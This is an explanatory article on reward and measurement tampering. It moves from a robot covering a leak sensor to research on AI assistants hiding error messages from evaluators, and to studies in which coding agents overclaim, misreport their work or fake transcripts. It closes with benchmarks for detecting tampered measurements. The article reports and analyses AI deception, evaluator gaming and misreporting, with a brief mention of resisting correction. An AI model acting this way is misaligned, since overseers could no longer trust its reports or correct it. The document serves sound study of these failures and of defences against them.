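The check doesn't penalise the robot for making silence more likely by fixing the drum. It also lets the robot wipe a dirty lens, which a strict ban on touching the sensor wouldn't. But it catches only tampering that the robot can foresee. If the robot didn't know that the power button affected the sensor, it would predict the same readings before and after pressing the button, and the check would allow it.

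MONA has a different limitation. It removes the incentive to prepare for a reward that arrives at a later step, such as by blocking the camera in the grid, but Farquhar and colleagues state that it can't prevent an undesired action that earns a high reward immediately. If throwing a cloth over the floor sensor set the flag in the same step, MONA would help only if the overseer saw what the robot was doing and disapproved.

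### Knowing that the sensor works

If silence is good evidence only when the sensor works, the designer could require the robot to know both that there is no leak and that the sensor is intact. With factive knowledge the second requirement would be redundant, since a robot that knew there was no leak would already be right about the drum. For a machine, though, it is a second stored belief, which needs its own evidence, such as a camera pointed at the sensor. The robot can cover that camera too. The designer then has to require a supported belief that the camera is intact, and each new requirement creates the need for another.

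The regress matters less if the evidence only has to be good enough. Suppose a manager in an office sees that the sensor is silent and wants to be 95% sure that there is no leak. She suspects that the robot covers the sensor on a fraction q of evenings, regardless of whether there is a leak. Her probability that the drum is sound is then:

```
(0.665 + 0.035 × q) / (0.695 + 0.305 × q)
```

If q is 0.1, she gets 0.921, which isn't enough. She needs q to be below about 0.019, so she must be at least 98% sure that the sensor is uncovered before she can rely on its silence. If the robot covers the sensor only when it has noticed a leak, even covering it on 0.6% of evenings would be too much.

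Now she points a camera at the sensor, and the picture shows that the sensor is uncovered. If she thinks a robot that covered the sensor would also manage to fake the picture one time in ten, her suspicion falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and her probability that the drum is sound rises to 0.953. She can stop without adding a third device. But if she thinks the robot would always fake the picture, the camera doesn't help, and her probability stays at 0.921. An extra layer helps to the extent that it is harder for the robot to tamper with than the layer below.

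A second floor sensor can help in a similar way. Leike and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that agents with several sources of information about their reward can detect and discard corrupted observations. Suppose the storeroom has two floor sensors with independent errors, and the program sets the flag only if both are silent. Without tampering or repairs, that happens on 63.5% of evenings. Covering one sensor raises the figure to 69.5%, so the robot gains little unless it can reach both, since covering both raises the figure to 100%.

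A more reliable place to stop is a check that the robot can't influence, such as the owner walking in at random times to look at the floor herself. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for a related problem, in which an agent behaves well only while a supervisor is present. In the example, covering the sensor saves the robot 1.025 units an evening compared with repairing after each alarm. If the owner checks on 5% of evenings, a penalty of 21 units for a covered sensor would cancel the saving. This works only if the robot can't predict her visits or lock the door.

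It is unclear how far such protection can go. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) object that standard models of reinforcement learning assume the agent can't corrupt its feedback, whereas a real agent is part of the same world as its reward program and its human supervisors. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may get around most defences. They would rather remove the agent's incentive to tamper, so that it doesn't matter how easy the sensor is to cover.

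The regress can also stop if the designer scores the robot on its own best estimate of the drum. The robot then has nothing to gain from fooling the sensor, so the designer doesn't need a guard for the sensor or a second guard for the first, though she still needs to trust the estimate.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to spoil an observation that it needs for its own decisions. If the robot steers around puddles with the same floor sensor that determines its reward, covering the sensor makes the puddles harder to avoid. If the reward comes from a separate sensor, the robot can cover that one and still see the puddles. The agent in Farquhar and colleagues' grid was in this second position, because blocking the camera didn't hide the board from the agent.

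### Tampering with beliefs

If the score depends on the robot's beliefs, the robot might tamper with them to raise it. It could write "no leak, probability 1" into its own memory, delete the record of covering the sensor, or alter the model that turns readings into probabilities. The post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* lists belief tampering separately from tampering with observations.

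Many theoretical models exclude memory tampering by assumption. They give the agent a perfect memory of everything it has done and observed, as Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). A real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it, and the agent's own actions could cause such a change.

Everitt and colleagues address this by specifying which model does the scoring. Suppose the robot is deciding at noon whether to erase its memory of covering the sensor. It could score the evening by the belief it will hold at closing time, which would be 0.957 if it erased the memory, or by its present model's prediction about the drum, which is 0.7. If it uses the present model, erasing the memory doesn't raise the score. Similarly, someone who cares about having her house insured has no reason to take a pill that would make her believe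 it is.

This still leaves a choice about how the robot expects to act later. If it considers that a different model might change its future actions, it may have a reason to protect its present model, and could resist when its designers try to correct a mistake. If it plans as though it will keep using its present model, Everitt and colleagues show that it has no reason to influence the model in either direction. They don't prefer either version outright, but the second seems safer for a robot with a faulty model of its drum, because it tolerates correction.

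The result assumes a fixed reward function and private beliefs, meaning beliefs that affect the world only through the robot's actions. A robot whose memory sits on a disk that other programs read doesn't have private beliefs. The result also concerns incentives, and a robot can come to hold a false belief without having an incentive to. Its designers may retrain its model on readings from a covered sensor, or a routine clean-up may delete the note about the cloth.

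None of this helps if the robot's score depends on what another person believes. Suppose the manager rewards the robot whenever she is at least 95% sure that there is no leak. A robot with an excellent model and a perfect memory can accurately predict that if it covers the sensor, she will be 95.7% sure every evening, while its own estimate for the drum stays at 0.7. Scoring the drum instead of her belief would remove the incentive, but that isn't possible if her approval is the only score the robot gets.

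## An assistant that hides error messages from its evaluator

Companies that train language models are often in the position of the manager who rewards a robot for what she believes about a drum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a model's attempts at a task and pick the one they prefer. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the model then trains to score well on it. If the model ran software on another computer, the evaluators may see only a log or a final summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this training favours when evaluators see only part of what happened.

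### What the evaluator scores

In Lang and colleagues' model, an assistant passes through a sequence of states s, such as "drivers installed" and then "installation failed". Each sequence has a true value to the evaluator, G(s), but she sees only a log. From the log she forms a belief about which sequences could have produced it, and she estimates the value by averaging over them:

```
G_obs(s)   her average estimate of the value, given the log that s produces
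J(π)       the average of G(s) when the assistant follows policy π
J_obs(π)   the average of G_obs(s) when the assistant follows policy π
```

A policy is a way of choosing actions. J measures how well a policy does, and J_obs measures how well it appears to do. When the evaluator compares two logs, she usually prefers the one with the higher estimated value, and she is more reliable when the difference is bigger. The training program wrongly treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that if each sequence always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the program learns G_obs instead of G. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

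### An installation that may fail

In Lang and colleagues' main example, the assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the card. The drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages when it installs CUDA, so a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden one subtracts a further r.

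Suppose r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time, as in one of the paper's experiments. If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values this log at −2. She values a log with a visible failure at −4, so hiding the failure raises her estimate from −4 to −2, even though it lowers the actual total from −4 to −5.

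| What the assistant does | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but training selects the one that suppresses errors.

The evaluator could prevent this by being very suspicious. If she assigns a probability h to a hidden failure, a silent log looks worth 1 − (5 + r)h to her, which is more than −4 whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). When r is 1, that threshold is about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that the assistant has hidden a failure would still reward it for doing so. When Lang and colleagues trained reward functions on the choices of a simulated evaluator, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly at h = 5/(5 + r).

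### Reading a clean log as "no errors"

An evaluator who concludes that there was no error because the log contains none is using negation as failure, though Lang and colleagues don't describe it this way. In the CUDA example, she would set h to 0. The silent log would then look worth 1, and the apparent value of suppressing errors would rise from 4.5 to 6. Her inference depends on the completeness condition, that any error would have appeared in the log, and the assistant decides whether that condition holds. The storeroom robot itself lost the information when it failed to record a puddle, whereas the assistant may know that the installation failed.

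Their other example has an evaluator who can mistake silence for success. The assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the installation worked or that the assistant never tried. A success adds 5 and a failure subtracts 1. The assistant can also turn on verbose logging, which confirms successes too, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter, so a success is then worth only 4. With a 50% chance of success, the values beyond those for Python are:

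| What the assistant does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if she is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent value if she is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy with normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the trusting evaluator, the assistant does best by not installing NumPy, because an installation it never attempts can't produce an error. The robot that stayed away from the drum passed its test in the same way. With the sceptical evaluator, the assistant does the work but fills the log with confirmations she doesn't want.

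Programmers can also build this mistake into software directly, without training a model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit program in a working system of AI agents that counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the audit left them out and reported that "all invariants hold". In a related fault, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code and passed for months.

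An evaluator who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and always suppressed errors would take a silent log as proof of failure and value it at −5. The apparent value of suppressing errors would fall to its true value of 3.0. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J for any ideal reasoner who knows the assistant's policy, though they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

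Lang and colleagues define two errors for each policy. Its overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the evaluator values its results too highly, counting zero when she doesn't. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for values that are too low. They then compare a policy π with a truly optimal policy π*:

```
deceptive inflation    E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*)   and   J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*)
overjustification      E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*)   and   J(π) < J(π*)
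```

Suppressing the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. Half the installations fail, and the evaluator overvalues each hidden failure by 3, so the average overestimation, E⁺, is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal logging.

Overjustification means giving up real value to avoid looking worse than one is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The verbose NumPy installation is another case, because it removes an underestimation error of 2.25 but loses 0.5 in true value.

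The theorem assumes that each sequence of states always produces the same log. Suppose that π maximizes J_obs but isn't truly optimal, and that π* is truly optimal but doesn't maximize J_obs. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻ for any policy. Since π looks better than π* but is worse, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger than that of π*. Either its E⁺ is higher, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which makes it a case of overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that the gain from misleading the evaluator must therefore be at least as large as the loss in true value. In the CUDA example, the gain is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

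"Deceptive" here doesn't imply that the assistant intends to deceive anyone. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will produce such policies, and the experiments use tiny worlds and simulated evaluators. Lang and colleagues also don't cover assistants that describe their own results, as most coding agents now do when they hand over their work.

### When a helpful assistant withholds information

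An assistant can have good reasons to limit what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an assistant who share a goal that only the person knows exactly. It defines an assistant's action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects and given the person strictly more information.

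In one of the paper's examples, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software but has no way to tell her. The best it can do is remove the incompatible versions, so whichever one she picks will work. She sees fewer versions, but if she knows how the assistant filters the list, she learns which ones are compatible.

An assistant may also withhold details because people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, leaving her to expect a value of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the difference between her options is small. Under one version of that assumption, she chooses the better setting with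 probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference she expects:

```
full manual      0.5 × 1 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86
short summary    4 × 0.982                         = 3.93
```

She does slightly better with the summary. The gain depends on that model of human error, but the assistant has no aim other than hers.

Emmons and colleagues' remaining reason is harder to accept. A person must choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to have powerful graphics cards so that her choice will reveal which type she prefers, and it can use that knowledge when it chooses for her later. The display is false, and many people would object to it even if it served them well.

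Hiding errors still doesn't help someone who needs to know about them. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, logging is off and a CUDA installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person should skip the experiment, since running it would lose 0.5 on average. With a log, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which gains 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns logging on.

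Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, there is always a best joint strategy in which it takes no interfering actions. A coding agent that writes a report is close to this situation, but reports take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so a missing error message doesn't prove that an assistant has bad aims. Whether the person ended up better off is more informative. The filtered list helped her choose, whereas suppressing the CUDA errors lowered the true value from 3.5 to 3.0.

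### What coding agents leave out

Coding agents can hide errors in the programs they write, the checks they run or their reports. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes programs that catch an error and carry on, so a failure looks like normal operation. The failures listed in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) include masking a warning or a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

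Tests often wouldn't reveal such problems. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests never ran 81.0% of the lines agents had added inside error-handling blocks in Python, or 86.0% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. An untested error handler may still work correctly, so these figures don't measure how often agents suppress errors.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating on tests more directly. Its coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, so an agent that passes must have cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

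There is more evidence about reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which agents had broken tools or missing files, to see whether they would admit that they couldn't do the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, instead used tasks that were tedious but possible. They asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. The last three columns divide up the incomplete reviews:

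| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

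A reader who sees no mention of unread files will probably assume every file was read. Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims, but about two thirds of its incomplete reviews would have misled a reader in this way.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the collections. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to leaving files unread missed 76.8%, but they had warned their readers. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

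Other studies also find that errors in agents' reports mostly make their work look better. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a final version of a file that it had never run. The record didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

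*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,879 failed attempts at everyday tasks such as managing email and payments. The agents recorded 1,425 of them, or 76%, as successes. Two other agent designs recorded a success every time they finished, so their status field gave no information about whether the task had succeeded.

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it out of the report. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders where a planted file could run in place of a legitimate one. The planted file ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of them but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. In one trial, GLM-5.3 claimed the file had never run, but an independent log recorded 19 runs.

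These problems also occur in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, and that share grew over time even as the episodes became less common. The figure leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

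Yang, He and colleagues (2026) partly filled that gap in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by checking a random sample of 435 reports against the record. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They don't break the rate down by model, but their sessions come from a collection that Tang and colleagues also studied. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses they annotated from it.

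In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and kept only a summary line that gave the number of files checked. That line can appear whether or not the checker finds problems. The agent had filtered out the lines where an error would have appeared, but it treated the absence of errors as a finding and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

It isn't clear how much of this behaviour comes from evaluators who couldn't see enough. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from reporting that it was done, and the difference would have appeared only on longer tasks.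 Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Modelling what the evaluator could see

One fix is to tell the training program what the evaluator could see. If it is also given her belief that a silent log had a 50% chance of hiding a failure, it can interpret her choice as a judgment about both possibilities, weighted equally, instead of about what really happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples where ordinary training picked the wrong policy. The corrected program picked the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck.

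It still suppressed errors in the CUDA example above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value she places on the two. If she thinks each is equally likely, true rewards of 10 for each fit her choices, but so do 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. With the second pair, the program would value normal logging at −1.5 and suppression at 8. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help it choose between the pairs.

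In the NumPy example, the evaluator's choices do determine the values. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases a small mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake in the values. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of broader features. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the training program had information about the evaluators' beliefs, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent such beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

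### Rewarding evidence of success

Another fix is to reward the assistant only for success that the log confirms. In the CUDA example, the evaluator could treat every silent log as a hidden failure. The evaluator would then value suppressing errors at 3.0 and normal logging at 3.5, so training would favour normal logging.

This strictness causes a problem when the assistant should stop. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, stopping after the drivers is best, with a true value of 1, while trying to install it is worth −2.5. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −4.4. Training would therefore favour an attempt that will probably fail, to show that the assistant isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues count this as overjustification.

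The evaluator could avoid both problems if the log also recorded that the assistant had deliberately stopped. (The paper does not propose this extension of the example.) Silence would then have only one explanation, and every policy would look exactly as good as it is. The entry would have to be reliable, though, because an assistant that could write "not attempted" after a failure would have a new way to hide the failure.

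Evaluators can also reward an agent for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. They tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may have helped, but we can't tell without a comparison to models that didn't have it, and it didn't prevent most of the incomplete reviews from being misleading.

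A more direct approach is to check reports against the full record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for evidence behind each claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to look for such claims. The detector can be too strict. It rejected an agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

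Li and colleagues turn such checks into a training signal. One model searches the full record for deception, a verifier checks its accusations, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by misleading the evaluator. In the CUDA example, suppressing errors looks 1 point better to the evaluator than normal logging, and half the installations fail, so the penalty for each hidden failure would have to exceed 2 if the monitor caught them all, or 4 if it caught half. In tests on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues' method reduced deception more than the alternatives they tried.

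These checks depend on a complete and accurate record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In that incident, OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A monitor reading those transcripts would be in the same position as the evaluator with the log, unless the record came from software that the agents couldn't alter.

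## Benchmarks for telling real success from tampered measurements

If an agent can alter a log or cover a sensor, a clean record may show only that the agent tampered with it. A model that predicts the record may contain better evidence than the record does. Suppose a model predicts that a storeroom's leak sensor will stay silent tonight because a robot is about to cover it with a cloth. The model outputs only "silent", but its internal calculations probably include information about the cloth. Some researchers are trying to extract this kind of information, and they have built datasets to measure how well their methods work.

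### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Xu and Cotra described the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their setup, a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of cameras watching a diamond in a vault. A model may predict that the cameras will still show the diamond in an hour either because the diamond will stay in the vault or because someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only seems to. Latent knowledge is whatever the model uses to make its prediction but doesn't reveal in it, such as the fact that someone tampered with a camera.

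Training the model to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" may not teach it to report the truth, because designers can grade its answers only when they are sure of the truth themselves, and in those cases the cameras are usually right. The model could learn to report whether the diamond is there, or to report whether the cameras would show one. Both rules give the right answer throughout training and differ only when someone tampers with the cameras. More training cases of the same kind wouldn't help, just as more comparisons didn't help the training program in the CUDA example choose between two sets of rewards. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

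### Four datasets with known answers

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the problem into experiments on language models. Each example is a text with a true outcome and several yes-or-no measurements of that outcome. They built four datasets:

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | How every measurement can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
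| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still contains a "Diamond" object after a "protector" and a "robber" have run their code | The greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and the printed contents | The code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and fakes the other two readings |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its target profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank, and follows up transactions | The AI fakes the website, the call and the transactions |
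| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | The edited passage seems to contain positive emotions, predictions, and a reference to a film | Other edits add similar content |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description says | The program's results on five to ten tests | The program is wrong but passes the tests |

In one example from the last dataset, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there.

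Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The trusted vault programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, none of which can make the measurements show a diamond that isn't there. The untrusted vault programs add 76 harder kinds. In the function correctness dataset, the trusted programs have at most four lines.

Roger and colleagues have in mind a company that might first train a model to imitate people, while its staff can still follow what the model does and rule out tampering. The company might then train the model by rewarding good measurements, after which the model's actions could become too hard to follow. In the storeroom, the trusted evenings would be those when the robot did only things the manager understood.

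An untrusted example is a real positive if the outcome is good and all the measurements are positive. It is a fake positive if all the measurements are positive but the outcome is bad. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, which divide up as follows:

| What the measurements show | Is the diamond there? | Share of untrusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| All positive (real positive) | Yes | 40% |
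| All positive (fake positive) | No | 10% |
| All negative | No | 35% |
| Some positive, some negative | Usually not | 15% |

A detection method is given the texts, the measurements and labels for which examples are trusted. It isn't given the true outcomes in the untrusted part, so none of its examples are marked as successful tampering. Its score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

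### How the detectors work

Most of the methods start with a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements, separately and together. As the model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers called internal activations. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The methods differ mainly in which examples they use to train the probe.

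One simple baseline trains a model on only the trusted examples, in the hope that it will learn to track the diamond instead of the measurements. A second uses the measurement predictor's confidence, since the predictor may be less sure of a positive result that depends on a strange trick.

Probing for evidence of tampering relies on attempts that failed. Suppose the storeroom has two floor sensors, and the robot tries to cover both but misses one. If the drum leaks, one sensor raises an alarm while the other stays silent. The method has three steps:

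1. Collect the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree.
2. Train a probe to tell them apart from the trusted examples, where nobody tampered.
3. Apply the probe to untrusted examples in which all the measurements are positive, and treat those that most resemble the failed attempts as fake.

This works if successful tampering produces activations similar to those of failed tampering.

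Dirtiness probing instead trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. All untrusted positives differ somewhat from the trusted ones, but the fake ones may differ more. The probe may therefore classify the fakes as untrusted with higher confidence, even though its training labels don't identify them as fake.

Probing after concept erasure (PACE) removes information about the measurements before looking for the outcome. A probe trained on the trusted examples could rely on "the measurements will be positive", which is true of real and fake positives alike. PACE therefore finds the direction in which the activations differ between positive and negative measurements, then removes that direction from each list of activations z:

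```
d  =  average z when all measurements are positive
      − average z when at least one is negative
n  =  d / (length of d)
z  becomes  z − (z · n) n
```

PACE computes the averages from untrusted examples, then trains a probe on the trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The probe has to use whatever information is left, which may include whether the diamond is there.

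Exclusion fine-tuning (EFT) retrains the model itself. Suppose the model computes whether the diamond is there, detects signs that the code altered each measurement, and combines the two to make its predictions. EFT keeps training the model's prediction for each measurement on all the examples, but trains the combined prediction, "all measurements positive", on everything except the untrusted positives. Without those examples, signs of tampering are less useful for the combined prediction, so it may come to depend only on whether the diamond is there.

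### How well the detectors worked in 2023

To estimate the best possible score, Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true outcomes. The table compares the most successful method on each dataset with the baselines and with this ceiling:

| Dataset | Size of model (parameters) | Best method | Compared with the baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million | Evidence of tampering | Much better | Somewhat below |
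| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | Evidence of tampering | Better | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 7 billion | Evidence of tampering | Better | Well below |
| Function correctness | 2 billion | A simple baseline | – | Far below |

On the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues report scores of 0.93 for probing for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for EFT. A score of 0.93 means that the probe ranks the real positive above the fake one in 93 out of 100 random pairs. They write in one place that four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that none did.

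The stories were harder. Dirtiness probing and PACE also beat the baselines on them, but EFT did poorly. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. The trusted stories are all in very simple English, while many untrusted stories involve an AI that makes real money through hacking or forgery. A detector that flags anything that sounds dishonest would reject some real successes.

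On function correctness, the probes and EFT did worse than the baselines. The model wasn't very good at predicting which tests a program would pass, so the detectors had less information to extract. Roger and colleagues think this was the main reason for the low scores.

It's also unclear how much the diamond result depends on the model understanding the code. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, most of the scores barely changed. The model may therefore have learned patterns in the dataset instead of using what it already knew about Python. The scores were also similar on kinds of action that the detectors hadn't seen in training, but the same people had written those actions in the same style.

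### What a detector adds to "avoid X"

A silent sensor is evidence about the drum, and a tampering detector adds evidence about why the sensor is silent. The diamond dataset gives an idea of how much a detector could help. Among its untrusted training examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so an owner who sees three good measurements should be 80% sure that the diamond is there. Without using the true outcomes, Roger and colleagues tried to choose a cutoff that would let through 5% of the fakes. With the probe for evidence of tampering, 3.8% got through.

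The cutoff would also reject some real successes. If the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width (an assumption that isn't in the paper), a detector with a score of 0.93 would reject about 38% of the real ones at that cutoff. The owner's confidence in the examples that pass would then be:

```
0.40 × 0.62 / (0.40 × 0.62 + 0.10 × 0.038)  =  0.985
```

Her confidence rises from 80% to 98.5%, but she has to investigate or discard many honest successes. That might be worthwhile for a drum of dangerous solvent but not for a routine coding task.

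In the storeroom, the new goal test might look like this (the rule is an application of the idea, not part of the paper):

```
leak_avoided ← all_sensors_silent ∧ not tampering_detected
```

The second condition now uses negation as failure. "Not tampering_detected" holds if nobody tampered, but also if the detector missed the tampering. The completeness condition used to be that a leak would set off a sensor, and now it is that tampering would set off the detector.

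One version of the stories dataset shows how this condition can fail. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering then stopped working. They suggest it learned to recognise "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "someone tampered". Both are true when a tampering attempt fails, but when one succeeds, the auditor finds nothing. Training a whole model to predict evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the measurement predictor, worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

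None of these methods needs the actual measurements to judge a new plan, because the detector works on the model's predictions, so a designer could check a plan before the agent carries it out. This matters when the harm would be permanent, as with the softbot that might delete files without a backup. But the detector can't catch tampering that the model doesn't predict, as with the learning agent that hadn't learned that its button cut the sensor's power.

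### Why tampering might leave traces

Roger and colleagues think that detecting tampering may be easier than extracting arbitrary facts from a model, although they call this view speculative. They argue in part that a botched attempt at tampering can leave evidence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras watching a diamond in a vault, the pictures disagree. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, however, the diamond usually just disappears and both cameras show an empty vault.

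They also argue that measurements agree for different reasons in real and fake successes. Two floor sensors stay silent for a single reason if the drum is sound and the floor is dry, but for two separate reasons if the robot has put a cloth over each. A model that predicts both readings may therefore calculate them differently in the two cases, and a detector might pick up the difference. EFT tries to use this difference, but the evidence that it succeeds is weak. On the diamond dataset, a simpler version that didn't retrain the separate predictions scored 0.90, about the same as EFT.

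Both arguments require more than a single yes-or-no reading, because one such reading has nothing to be inconsistent with. A single video camera could be enough, because a fake video has many details that have to fit together.

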